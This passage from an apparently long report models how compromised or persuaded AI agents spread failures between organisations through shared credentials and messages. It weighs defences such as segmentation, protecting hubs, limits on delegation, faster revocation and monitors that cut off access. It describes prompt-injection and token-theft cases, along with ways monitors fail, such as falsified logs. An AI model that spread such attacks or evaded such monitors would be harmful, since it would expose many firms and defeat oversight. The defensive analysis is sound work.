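With one crossing for every 200 failed agents, the parts behave like the nodes of a small network with a branching ratio of 1.7. On average, the outbreak reaches nearly six of the ten parts, or about 3,400 agents, and it stays in the first part only about 18% of the time. Dividing the network therefore loses most of its benefit.

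The branching ratio between parts is the number of agents in a part, times *S*², times the number of crossings per failed agent. In this example, the ratio falls below 1 when there are fewer than about 0.003 crossings per failed agent. At 0.001, an outbreak reaches about one and a half parts on average.

Smaller parts can tolerate more leakage. With 100 agents in each part, the original 0.005 crossings would give a ratio of only 0.17. But making the parts smaller also cuts more of the links people use, so they will request more exceptions, and each exception may be a new leak. The owner's token that somebody gave to LiteLLM's experimental platform was a leak of this kind.

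### Messages that still cross

An organisation that divides its credentials may still let its agents message each other. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if messages are contagious by themselves, dividing only the credentials puts no limit on the outbreak. When *c′p* is 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of the network, whether the network has ten parts or a thousand.

Messages can also rejoin the parts when *c′p* is below 1. Suppose *c′p* is 0.4 and a persuaded agent also spreads failure through its credentials. With ten parts and no limits on who can message whom, about nine-tenths of the messages go to other parts. Each failed agent then causes about 0.36 failures in other parts, more than a hundred times what the ten parts can tolerate.

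If a persuaded agent could pass on only the message, the 583 agents in the first part would mislead fewer than 400 others before the messages died out. So an agent that can only change a delivery address is a much smaller leak than one that can reveal a password.

Nagaraj and Lee say that nobody currently divides the network of who can message whom. One way to start would be to limit messages between agents in different parts to fixed fields, which would keep many useful links while lowering *p*.

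### Protecting hubs

In an access graph, a platform with clients in several parts is an obvious route for failures to spread between those parts. An industry could divide its firms into ten groups, with no credentials linking one group to another, and one scheduling platform could still connect them all.

Network theorists call protecting individual nodes "immunisation". An immunised node can't fail or pass failure on. Immunising a random share *g* of nodes multiplies β by 1 − *g*, so stopping large outbreaks requires immunising at least 1 − 1/β of them. That is a third of the nodes at β = 1.5, but 90% at β = 10.

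Hubs make random protection very inefficient. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated an infection that nodes could recover from and catch again. In a network where all nodes had similar numbers of links, randomly immunising about 38% of them was enough to end the infection. In a very large network with extreme hubs, they found that random immunisation had to cover every node, but immunising the best-connected nodes first ended the infection once about 16% of nodes were immune.

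Antivirus software is a real example of untargeted protection. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* points out that the software's use depends on the goodwill of users and system managers, so it works much like random immunisation. It is very valuable to each user, but viruses still survive for a long time in the network. Asking every firm to improve its own security would probably have a similar result if the large platforms were no safer than before.

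In the earlier network with uneven platforms, 1% of platforms were hubs and β was about 10. Making only those hubs immune would lower β to about 0.09. Immunising platforms at random would bring β below 1 only after about 90% of them were immune.

Finding the hubs normally requires a map of the network, which nobody has for agents' credentials. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that the most effective methods need information that is rarely available in practice. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, by Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, proposes a method that works without a map, which is to pick nodes at random and immunise a random neighbour of each. Because a hub has many neighbours, it is likely to be chosen. In networks with extreme hubs, this reduced the share that needed immunising from nearly 100% to about 25%. *Improving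 immunization strategies*, by Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), describes another method that uses only local information and is almost as efficient as targeting the hubs directly.

A regulator could use the same idea to find large agent platforms. Suppose the uneven network has 1,000 platforms, ten of which are hubs, and about 4,000 client organisations. If the regulator asked 100 random organisations to each name one random platform that holds their credentials, the answers would have about a 94% chance of including all ten hubs. They would also include nearly 50 small platforms, so the regulator would need to inspect fewer than 60 platforms instead of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues add that naming others is harder to manipulate than reporting on oneself, which would help if platforms preferred to look small.

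The survey would need to be thorough, because in this example β would still be about 1.1 if the regulator missed one hub and made the other nine immune.

However, no real platform is immune, and protecting hubs against their clients doesn't stop someone from attacking a hub directly. The attacker in the Context.ai case got in with an employee's stolen login. Hub protection makes such break-ins rarer, but when one succeeds, it may still expose all of the hub's clients.

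### Choosing which links to cut

A node's number of links can also be misleading. In Powell's Windows network, two heavily connected machines led to few others. It may be better to cut the links that lie on the largest number of possible routes through the network.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied identity snowball attacks using data from a real organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 user accounts. In these attacks, an attacker takes over one machine, uses the credentials of the people logged in there to take over machines where those people have administrator rights, and repeats the process. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, 981 would have let an attacker reach more than 1,000 others.

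Their system, Heat-ray, works in rounds:

1. The software samples the shortest routes between machines and counts how many use each link.
2. It looks for a small set of links whose removal would split the network into large pieces. This is known as a sparsest cut.
3. It shows an administrator 900 proposed changes, many of which cover a whole group of links.
4. The administrator accepts the ones that would not stop people from doing their jobs.
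5. The software uses these decisions to estimate how costly it would be to remove each remaining link, and starts again.

Dunagan and colleagues compared the result with simpler rules that look only at each group's or account's own links:

| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to logging in on one machine | 776 |
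| Remove administrator rights from large groups with rights on many machines | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The first round required only 78 changes. Nine of them removed administrator rights from groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 affected automated scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account. If an attacker controlled any of those machines, the script's next login would give the attacker access to all the others. The safer version gives the script a temporary account on each machine that works only on that machine. Dunagan and colleagues changed one script in this way with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

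Most of the later changes were instructions for people with powerful accounts to log in only from their own computers. These users kept their rights over other machines but stopped leaving usable credentials on them. Agent platforms could apply the same principle by keeping powerful tokens away from any program that reads strangers' emails or web pages.

The researchers calculated the drop from 981 to 41 on a map of the network, using about a week of login data from 2007. They accepted or rejected the proposals themselves, with guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. The study is good evidence that a few badly placed links can cause most of the exposure, but it doesn't show whether everyone could still work after all the changes.

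Later researchers have paid more attention to how attackers respond. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) studies attacks of this kind on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing logins. It considers the worst case, in which the attacker can see the graph and choose the best response to the defender's cuts. It also describes earlier methods for finding the best links to block, including some for larger networks and one that trains a neural network to imitate the attacker.

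All of this work depends on a map of who can access what. A single organisation can make one from its own records, although the map would be very useful to an attacker. When credentials cross between organisations, each organisation can see only the links to and from its own systems.

### Different models as a barrier

Using different AI models can slow contagion if an attack works on only some of them. Suppose β is 1.5 and the agents in a network are split evenly and at random between two models. An attack that works on only one model can cross about half of the links, so β falls to 0.75 and there are no large outbreaks.

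How agents are divided among models matters as much as the number of models. If 80% of agents run the same model, an attack on that model has a β of 1.2. A large outbreak then reaches 31% of those agents, or about 25% of the whole network.

Operators could also assign models by part, with five of the ten parts running one model and five running the other. An attack on one model would then spread as fast as before inside its first part, but most crossings would land in parts it couldn't affect. With the leak from the earlier example, the branching ratio between parts would fall from 1.7 to about 0.76. Mixing the models within each part works better against this attack, because it prevents the first large outbreak. Assigning them by part may be easier for firms that want all their agents to run the same model.

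Diversity does not protect against a stolen token, which works whatever model the agent runs. It may also do little against persuasive messages, which spread between different agent frameworks in the earlier experiments, although some models resisted them better than others.

An attacker can also adapt to a diverse network. In the evenly mixed network, making the attack a third more likely to succeed on each link would raise β to 1, and adding a second attack that worked on the other model would return it to 1.5. Nagaraj and Lee therefore prefer segmentation against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who improves the attack within one part still can't leave that part as long as the boundaries hold.

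### What this means for agent platforms

A platform can divide its store of tokens without asking its clients to give up any links. In the earlier example where each platform had 100 clients, β was 1.98. If each platform splits its tokens into ten stores of ten clients each, and an intruder who gets into one store can't open the others, β falls to 0.18 and a direct break-in exposes about five clients on average instead of 50.

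This arrangement can tolerate many imperfect boundaries, since β would stay below 1 as long as fewer than about 45% of break-ins opened all ten stores. The network of 10,000 agents could tolerate far fewer because each of its parts was large enough to produce hundreds of chances to leak. But even one break-in that opens all ten stores exposes every client, so a platform should aim for a rate far below 45%.

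Clients' token stores are separate only if no single login or key opens them all. Encrypting each client's tokens does little if one program can decrypt everything. Some program must always be able to read the tokens, because the platform needs to use them even when nobody at the client is working. The platform could run a separate program for each client, with access only to that client's tokens. This costs more, and somebody still has to manage the programs, ideally from accounts that can't read the tokens.

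Each organisation could also have its own copy of an agent, with a separate identity and memory. In the first worked example, taking over a scheduling agent with tokens for five firms caused an average of 11 nodes to fail. If each firm had a separate copy, taking over one copy would cause an average of three to fail. But an attacker who sent the same harmful email to all five copies might take over all of them and do as much damage to the firms as before. Separate copies therefore help most when the attacker can't easily reach every firm's copy.

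For hubs with many clients, dividing the token store is probably the most useful of these changes. Smaller stores limit how many clients a break-in exposes, and they work well alongside better protection at the hub's entrance, which makes break-ins rarer.

### What dividing a network costs

Separate agents can't do everything that a shared one can. An agent that arranges a meeting between a law firm and a builder needs to know when both are free. If each firm has its own agent, the agents must exchange messages, which replaces a credential link with a message link. This is usually worthwhile if the messages can contain only free times, but then the agents can't send each other any other kind of request. If the builder wants to move the meeting because of a problem at a building site, a person may have to phone the law firm.

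Segmentation is least disruptive where the network already has clusters. If 95% of a hospital's links are to other health organisations, dividing the economy by sector would cut only the other 5%. A bank or delivery company that serves every sector would lose many more links, or would need so many exceptions that the boundaries would give little protection. Even within one organisation, reviewers found that only 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 proposals would let people carry on with their work.

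Cutting a link can also remove a useful backup. In the earlier example of two platforms with unrelated failures, adding the second platform reduced a firm's downtime from about 88 hours a year to one, but that platform needs its own token for the firm's systems. If a break-in through that token would stop the firm for 20 days (480 hours), cutting the link saves working time only if the yearly chance of such a break-in is above about 18%. If half of the downtime comes from a cloud provider that both platforms use, the backup saves only about 44 hours a year, and the threshold falls to about 9%.

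This comparison counts only the firm's own lost hours, not stolen data or harm to its clients and suppliers. Including those losses could justify cutting the link even if a break-in were much less likely. But the firm may not have to choose. It could set up and test the second platform, then keep the token itself and hand it over only during an outage. The backup would take longer to start, but an attacker who broke into the second platform on an ordinary day would find no token to steal.

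## Narrower permissions, faster revocation and prevention

A firm that needs a link can still make it less dangerous. Narrower permissions and faster revocation both lower the transmission probability, *q*. In the first worked example, three onward credentials per firm and a *q* of 0.4 gave a β of 1.2. If narrower permissions lowered *q* to 0.3, β would be 0.9 with all three credentials still in place. A firm can also prevent an agent from taking irreversible actions, which mainly reduces the harm at each organisation a failure reaches.

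### Passing on only part of an agent's authority

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, and a careless handover lets the second agent do everything the first one could. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a rule against this. An agent's scope lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take and the classes of data it may see. It also lists combinations of actions that the agent may not carry out in one session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents works out the new scope:

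1. Keep only the resources, actions and data classes that the first agent has and the second agent's role allows.
2. Combine both lists of forbidden combinations.
3. Give the second agent a damage budget no larger than the first agent's, and subtract whatever the chain has already used.

Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if it is in scope and its score fits within the agent's remaining budget. Muruaga proves in Theorem 4.6 that an agent can never reach a resource that the agent before it in the chain could not. The second agent's resources are a subset of the first agent's, and its remaining budget is no larger, so the first agent could reach everything the second can. The same argument applies to each later agent in the chain.

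Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an outside email and 0.88 for a live database. The default setting cuts the budget to 70% of its previous value at each hop. If the first agent has an unused budget of 1 and all five resources in scope, the second has 0.7 and can reach only the calendar and the document. The fourth has 0.34 and can reach only the calendar. Under the theorem alone, all four agents could keep a budget of 1, so the protection depends on how much the operator chooses to cut.

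The rule limits only the authority that passes down the chain. If the team document contains a password, whoever controls the second agent can use that password without any of the chain's limits. The law firm's credentials for its court filing service didn't come from the scheduling agent, so the rule doesn't limit them either. Narrower scopes make such credentials harder to reach, which lowers *q*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that β stays below 1.

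Muruaga ran 99 test chains of two to eight hops, and the software made the right decision in all of them. That mainly confirms that the code follows the rule. A harder test imitated a model under an attacker's full control, by inserting a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. It covered 609 combinations of task and attack:

| Kind of attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
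|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing things, such as scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Much of the protection against theft came from the forbidden combinations, which somebody has to think of in advance. On another benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from it. The software also let through 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm, because these needed only a single permitted action. An attacker can also get through by reading a file in one session and sending it in another. With the limits in place, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve risky steps, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could.

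These results assume a trusted gateway that monitors every action and that the attacker can't break into. A builder, a supplier and an accountant share no such gateway. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that rules such as "read-only" rarely carry over when a token moves between organisations. Kolhe works at Okta, which sells identity software, but OAuth's lack of an agreed way to follow a chain of agents supports the claim.

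Part of the rule could work without a shared gateway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes tokens that carry their own limits, which each holder can tighten but not loosen. A supplier could check such a token without contacting the builder. The damage budget is harder to share because it needs a running total, and the supplier doesn't know how much the builder's agents have already used.

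### Revocation time and the threshold

The branching ratio, β, is roughly the rate at which each failed node causes others to fail, multiplied by the revocation time. Suppose an attacker who controls one node gets into 0.2 new nodes per hour. If the victim revokes the stolen credentials after 10 hours, β is 2. Revoking them after 5 hours lowers β to the threshold of 1, and revoking them after 4 hours lowers it to 0.8.

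β depends on the average revocation time, which a few slow firms can dominate. If nine firms out of ten take one hour to revoke access and the tenth takes 91, the average is 10 hours and β is still 2.

Multiplication overstates the spread once an attacker starts to run out of links. If each node has ten links and the attacker crosses each one at a rate of 0.02 per hour, the expected number crossed after *T* hours is 10(1 − e^(−0.02*T*)). This formula gives 1.8 after 10 hours and 0.8 after 4, close to the simple estimate. But it gives 9.5 after 150 hours and nearly 10 after 300, so cutting revocation time from 300 hours to 150 prevents almost none of the spread. With this formula, the example with one slow firm in ten would give a β of about 1.0 instead of 2.

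The faster an attacker spreads, the less time the victim has to cancel access. At 20 new nodes per hour, the victim would have three minutes, which is too little time for a process that waits for a person to act.

### How long cancellation takes in practice

Revocation time includes noticing the misuse, deciding to act and making the cancellation take effect everywhere. In the Drift case, revoking the Salesforce tokens took 12 days. The attacker finished copying Cloudflare's data on 17 August 2025, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025), and Cloudflare first heard about it on 23 August. The attacker had six days to use the 104 Cloudflare tokens in that data before Cloudflare knew it had to replace them. At 0.2 nodes per hour, the attacker would have broken into about 29 more nodes in that time. Nobody seems to have used the tokens, so slow revocation doesn't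 always lead to further spread.

Cancelling only some credentials can be nearly as bad as cancelling none. Aqua Security (2026), the company behind the scanner Trivy, reports that attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers used the remaining access for the 19 March attack that led to the first LiteLLM compromise. Mondoo, a security company, adds that the replacement took a few days, so the attackers could have used an old token to copy the new credentials. Cancelling all the old credentials before issuing any new ones would have been safer, but the systems that used them would have stopped working in the meantime.

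An intruder may also create new ways to get in. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the Drift attacker set up at least one new user account in early September, which could have remained usable after the stolen tokens stopped working.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports that 64% of the working credentials it found in 2022 still worked four years later. It says that teams avoid replacing them because they fear outages. These credentials were in public code, and their owners may be less careful than an agent platform.

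### Short-lived tokens and shared signals

A token that a service can check offline is very hard to cancel early, but a short lifetime reduces the time between a decision to cancel and its effect. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, so an agent loses access within that time if the issuer refuses to renew its token. The alternative, checking with the issuer at every use, slows down every transaction.

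Short token lifetimes don't reduce the time it takes to notice a theft. If that takes ten days, cutting the lifetime from one day to five minutes only reduces the total exposure from eleven days to ten. During those ten days, an intruder who controls the platform can keep renewing tokens just as the platform does. Frequent renewal also makes agents more dependent on the login service, because they start to lose access if it is down for more than five minutes.

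Companies could also use a standard called the Shared Signals Framework to tell each other automatically when they cancel access. Kolhe argues that the Drift victims had no such channel, so each company checked the stolen tokens on its own.

However, a cancellation can arrive and still have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent cancellations to two receivers, each meant to pass them on to four gateways that check agents' requests. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers blocked the path from one of them to its gateways. Of 225 requests made after the cancellation, 112 still took effect. When the path was open, none did. The 112 were the requests assigned to the blocked gateways, so the figure doesn't measure how often this fault occurs. The experiment shows that the sender should ask every gateway for confirmation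 and check that the old access has stopped working. That is harder between companies, because the sender can't inspect the other company's gateways.

Cancelling an agent's token may also fail to stop work already under way. The agent may have queued a payment before the firm cancelled the token, and the queue may never check the token again. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), such actions went through in all three test runs that relied on cancellation alone. The actions did not go through when the service carrying them out also refused anything based on the cancelled permission. The tests were small and used no real outside service, and the method requires every service that might hold queued work to cooperate.

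### Rate limits and automatic cut-offs

A rate limit slows the spread, which gives the victim more time to cancel access. The ConnectWise attackers could try 2,250 organisations in under a minute. A limit of ten attempts per minute would have stretched that to almost four hours. Each organisation sees only the attempts on its own systems, so the limit has to apply at a point that all the attempts pass through, such as Microsoft's login service. The limit would also slow down a backup product that has a good reason to contact every client at once.

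An automatic cut-off cancels access when a monitor sees something suspicious. Nagaraj and Lee give the average time to detection as

Δ/2 + Δ ln(1/α)/*I*,

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated false-alarm level and *I* is the average amount of information in each check. With hourly checks, an *I* of 1 (an invented value) and a cut-off that works immediately, the results are:

| Tolerated false-alarm level | Average delay | β at 0.2 new nodes per hour |
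|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 hours | 0.70 |
| 1% | 5.1 hours | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 7.4 hours | 1.48 |

An operator who wants fewer false alarms could therefore push the network over the threshold. Checking every ten minutes would cut each delay to a sixth if each check was as informative as before. Extra monitors help little if they all read the same log, because an attacker who falsifies that log misleads all of them.

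False alarms matter because a cut-off is itself an outage. Suppose a cut-off stops a platform with 700 clients for eight hours, so that they lose 5,600 firm-hours in total. If each client would have lost 20 hours to the break-in, or 14,000 firm-hours in total, a correct cut-off saves at most 8,400 firm-hours. Two false alarms for every real one would more than cancel out that saving.

Cutting off access in response to real attacks has also caused long interruptions. After the Drift theft, Salesloft initially gave no date for restoring service, according to CPO Magazine. The Record reports that Google also disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

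A more precise cut-off would do less damage. Suppose two firms have authorised the same specialist agent and one withdraws its authorisation. If the system cancels everything downstream of that firm, the other firm loses the agent as well. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) found that this approach wrongly cut off an average of 5.9 agents in simulated networks of 100, and 79.7 in more densely linked networks of 2,000. Cancelling only within one firm's systems misses agents elsewhere that relied on the withdrawn permission. The paper's method cancels only the agents that have no other valid authorisation. That is sensible when a contract ends, but if an attacker controls the specialist agent, both firms need to cut it off.

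### Actions that nobody can undo

Some harm is permanent by the time anyone detects it, such as a payment that the sender can't recall or a private file that strangers have already copied. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection after the act can't lower this kind of harm, and that the only ways to do so are to remove the agent's ability to cause it and to reduce the share of agents exposed to the same fault.

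Their Theorem 2.11 describes a large population in which each irreversible act costs *H*. An agent commits one with probability *u* in a normal period. When a shared fault occurs, the probability rises to *v* for the share *g* of agents that are exposed to it. Prevention removes a share *w* of that increase. With *f* as the chance of the shared fault and τ as the level for expected shortfall, as before, the average cost per agent in the worst periods approaches

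*H*[*u* + *g*(*v* − *u*)(1 − *w*)*f*/(1 − τ)].

Suppose *H* is £10,000, *u* is 0.1%, *v* is 10%, *f* is 3% and τ is 95%. If every agent is exposed and there is no prevention, the cost is £604. Either halving the share of agents exposed or preventing half of the extra acts lowers it to £307. Preventing 90% of the extra acts lowers it to £69, while better detection leaves it at £604.

The formula has no term for detection because Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection always comes after the act. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Their Theorem 1.6, for a single agent, similarly assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible act. Their first simulation relaxes this by letting reviewers block some of these acts. Review before the act is useful there but not enough, because about 0.066% of sessions still end in an irreversible act, which is 660 a year for a firm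 with a million sessions a year.

A later chapter makes the stronger assumption that the act takes no time and that no intervention while the agent is running changes how often such acts happen. If they happen at a rate of Λ per hour, the chance of at least one in *T* hours is 1 − e^(−Λ*T*), however good the monitoring is. At 0.01 per hour, that is 63% over 100 hours. But if a monitor notices other signs of trouble and switches the agent off after 10 hours, the chance falls to about 10%, because an agent that is off can't send payments. The assumption excludes this case, so the result is too pessimistic for cascades, where detection can't undo the first firm's loss but can stop the agent before it does the same to another 699.

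Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result changes if an act becomes final only some time after it starts. They classify settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because these change what the agent can do on its own. But a bank that holds payments to new accounts for 24 hours gains nothing unless somebody spots the bad payments in that time. With the average delay of about five hours in the earlier example, a monitor would often catch a payment during a 24-hour hold, but seldom one that becomes final within an hour. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on checks that come too late, but a weak one against monitoring in general.

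Human approval can also stop an action before it happens. In Muruaga's system, each approval covers one exact action, and the software blocked an agent that tried to reuse an approval with different details. The tests used simulated approvals, so they don't show how often a real person would notice a bad payment. If reviewers caught 95% of 700 fraudulent payments, 35 would still go through, while none would if the agents couldn't pay new accounts.

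Removing the ability completely may make the agent useless for the job. Nagaraj and Lee describe a compromise that trading firms already use, a fixed limit on order size at the gateway. The agent can still place orders up to that limit.

### The measures and their evidence

The table combines these measures with those from earlier sections. "Model" means a proof, simulation or calculation, "experiment" means a controlled test, and "field" means evidence from real organisations. "None" means there is no good evidence of a benefit. The field evidence is mostly about outages, and much of it predates AI agents.

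| Measure | Contagion | Dependence failure | Common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the network | Model | Model, for large shared losses; can remove backups | None |
| Protecting hubs | Model | None | None |
| Cutting badly placed links | Model, using a real network's data | None; can remove backups | None |
| Separate token stores for a platform's clients | Model | None | None |
| Using different AI models | Model; in experiments, some attacks still spread | None | Experiment; some joint errors remain |
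| Checking messages and isolating agents | Experiment | None | None |
| Narrower scope and limits on delegation | Model and experiment | None | None |
| Faster revocation and short-lived tokens | Model | None; can cause outages | None |
| Shared revocation signals | Experiment, within one team's systems | None | None |
| Rate limits | Model | None | None |
| Automatic cut-offs | Model | None; can cause outages | None |
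| A second supplier or platform | None; adds links | Field | None if both share the faulty component |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | None | Field | None |
| Faster repair of shared components | None | None | Model and field |
| Removing or delaying irreversible actions | None; lowers harm more than spread | None | Model |

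## Who can reduce risk that crosses organisations

Most ways to limit a cascade cost one organisation money and mainly protect others. If a platform with 700 clients splits up its token store, it pays for the work, while its clients and the firms they deal with get most of the benefit.

### Why firms spend too little on protection

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using the example of two airlines that must each decide whether to screen bags. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline. Computer networks pose a similar problem.

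Suppose two linked firms take the place of the airlines. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a break-in that does damage at home and a 10% chance of passing one to the other firm. A break-in costs its victim £1,000, and a second one adds nothing. Protection costs £185 and removes both of those risks, but it doesn't stop a break-in that arrives from the other firm. The numbers are Kunreuther and Heal's, with pounds added, and they give these expected costs:

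| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects itself | A £185, B £185 | A £285, B £200 |
| Firm A does not | A £200, B £285 | A £280, B £280 |

If B protects itself, A should too, because A's costs are £185 with protection and £200 without. If B doesn't, A saves £5 by also staying unprotected, because a break-in from B might do the same damage even if A had protection. It is therefore stable for both firms to protect themselves or for neither to, although each pays £95 more if neither does.

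If A alone starts to pay for protection, A is £5 worse off and B is £80 better off.

The incentive can shrink much further in a larger network. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) reports that the value of protecting one machine in a large computer network approaches zero when nobody else has protection. If a firm has ten unprotected neighbours, each with a 10% chance of passing on a break-in, it has a 35% chance of not catching one from any of them. Protection worth £200 to an isolated firm is then worth about £70. With 50 such neighbours, it is worth about £1.

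Heal and Kunreuther also find that one well-placed firm can sometimes lead the others to protect themselves. An agent platform might be such a firm if most of the risk its clients face from other organisations comes through it.

Most models of this kind assume that firms act separately, but *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that real organisations also cooperate. In the example, B could pay A £20 to invest in protection, and both would gain. Such a deal is much harder for 700 clients who don't know each other. Kunreuther and Heal suggest industry associations as one way to coordinate, alongside regulation and taxes.

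### Underinvestment grows with reach

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 5.22 extends the argument to a whole network. Each firm chooses what share of break-ins starting in its own systems to prevent, and each extra percentage point costs more than the last. The firm considers only its own losses, including any from failures that spread to other firms and come back. The best level for the network also depends on the losses at every other firm that the firm's failures can reach.

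Suppose a platform's failures can spread to other firms but never come back to it. If the platform would choose to prevent a share *b* of break-ins, the best share for everyone is *b*(1 + *R*), up to a maximum of 100%, where *R* is the average number of other firms that fail when the platform does. For example, if *b* is 10% and a failure has a 0.4 chance of reaching each of five clients, *R* is 2 and the platform should prevent 30% of break-ins. With 20 clients, *R* is 8 and it should prevent 90%. A client with no onward links would already choose the best share for everyone, because its failures don't spread.

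Nagaraj and Lee simulated 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each. Under their parameters, firms left to themselves would prevent about 13% of break-ins on average, while preventing over 40% would be best for the network. Requiring that level reduced the modelled harm by 39.1%.

The result assumes that every firm loses the same amount from a failure, knows its risks, faces the same costs of prevention and owes other firms nothing for the harm it passes on. A real platform may lose customers or pay compensation after a break-in, which would give it a reason to do more prevention than the theorem predicts. The formula also works only below the threshold. The paper's list of assumptions describes contagion as travelling one step, but the theorem and the simulation count every path.

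Unlike Kunreuther and Heal, Nagaraj and Lee argue that persuasion can't work. In their model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its neighbours do, so there is no better stable outcome that persuasion could move the network to. They conclude that only cutting links or requiring prevention will close the gap.

The two-firm example contains both situations. If protection costs between £180 and £200, each firm will pay if it expects the other to. Between £200 and £280, each firm saves money by staying unprotected whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paid. The second range is wider, which supports Nagaraj and Lee. But with 50 unprotected neighbours, the first range stretches from about £1 to £200, so persuading a hub to pay first could meaningfully reduce risk in a dense network. Nagaraj and Lee also leave out payments between firms, and a binding contract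 could solve the problem without a regulator if few enough firms had to sign it.

### Who can see the links and cut them

Even a firm that wants to reduce the shared risk may be unable to. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 report at Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish three settings by the rules that the interacting agents have in common. They lead to different answers about who can act:

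| Setting | Who can map the links | Who can cut them | Who can reconstruct what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation, if it logs what its agents pass to each other |
| Several organisations share rules | Each maps its own; the operator of a shared system can combine the maps | Each stops its own agents; the operator can suspend a member or pause the system | The members together, if they can join their logs |
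| No one governs the whole | Nobody; each organisation sees only its own contacts | Each can withdraw its own agents, but nobody can stop the rest | Often nobody, because many agents have no verifiable identity |

Inside one organisation, the remaining problems are mostly technical. For example, helper agents may keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to all the helpers and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

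Shared rules can work between competing organisations. Reid and colleagues compare them to international aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine despite involving two regulators and two air traffic control systems. Organisations that share rules for agents would need a common way to identify each agent's owner, a duty to report incidents, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Each organisation would also sign its part of the log so that it couldn't later claim to have recorded something different, though the signature wouldn't prove that a recorded action took place.

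An organisation's own controls can still fail when its agent deals with another organisation. In Reid and colleagues' example, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

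In open environments, no organisation has the authority to issue identities to every agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An issuer that cancels a credential also has no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator can halt a cascade across several platforms, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection.

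The recorded incidents suggest that some firms can act without a formal agreement among the victims. After the Drift theft, for example, Salesforce could cancel all of Drift's access to its systems at once. Companies that issue tokens for widely used systems can therefore map and cut many of the links between organisations, although each controls only the links to its own systems.

### What the existing rules cover

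Financial regulators have gone furthest in overseeing shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, lets European supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also sell agent platforms, so supervisors may be able to examine at least some of those services. The UK has a similar regime under a 2023 law, and US regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks.

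According to Nagaraj and Lee, by August 2026 no regime had designated an AI model provider for its role in supplying financial agents. A small agent company is even less likely to be designated. These regimes also cover only finance, so they do not protect a builder and a law firm that share a scheduling platform.

DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which may be the closest thing to an official map of links between organisations. But the register doesn't list credentials, so it would miss an agent that an employee had connected by clicking "Allow". As a last resort, national regulators can also cut links by ordering financial firms to suspend or end their use of a critical supplier.

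The EU and UK regimes require an assessment of concentration but set no limit on it. Nagaraj and Lee propose caps on how much firms can depend on one supplier, plus a charge that rises with concentration, much as the largest banks must hold extra capital.

Incident reporting mostly records failures. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, and CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to set reporting rules for critical infrastructure. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board published FIRE, a common format for such reports. A bank that uses an agent platform still has these duties, but a platform outside the covered sectors may have none of its own. Reports from separate victims would be much more useful for tracing a cascade if each named the platform and the credential involved.

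Public databases of AI incidents are an even weaker source. Reid and colleagues note that these databases record incidents only after the harm becomes public, so they miss many failures that companies find and fix internally. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) recommends incident reporting designed for agents and says large AI companies should make voluntary commitments that outsiders can verify.

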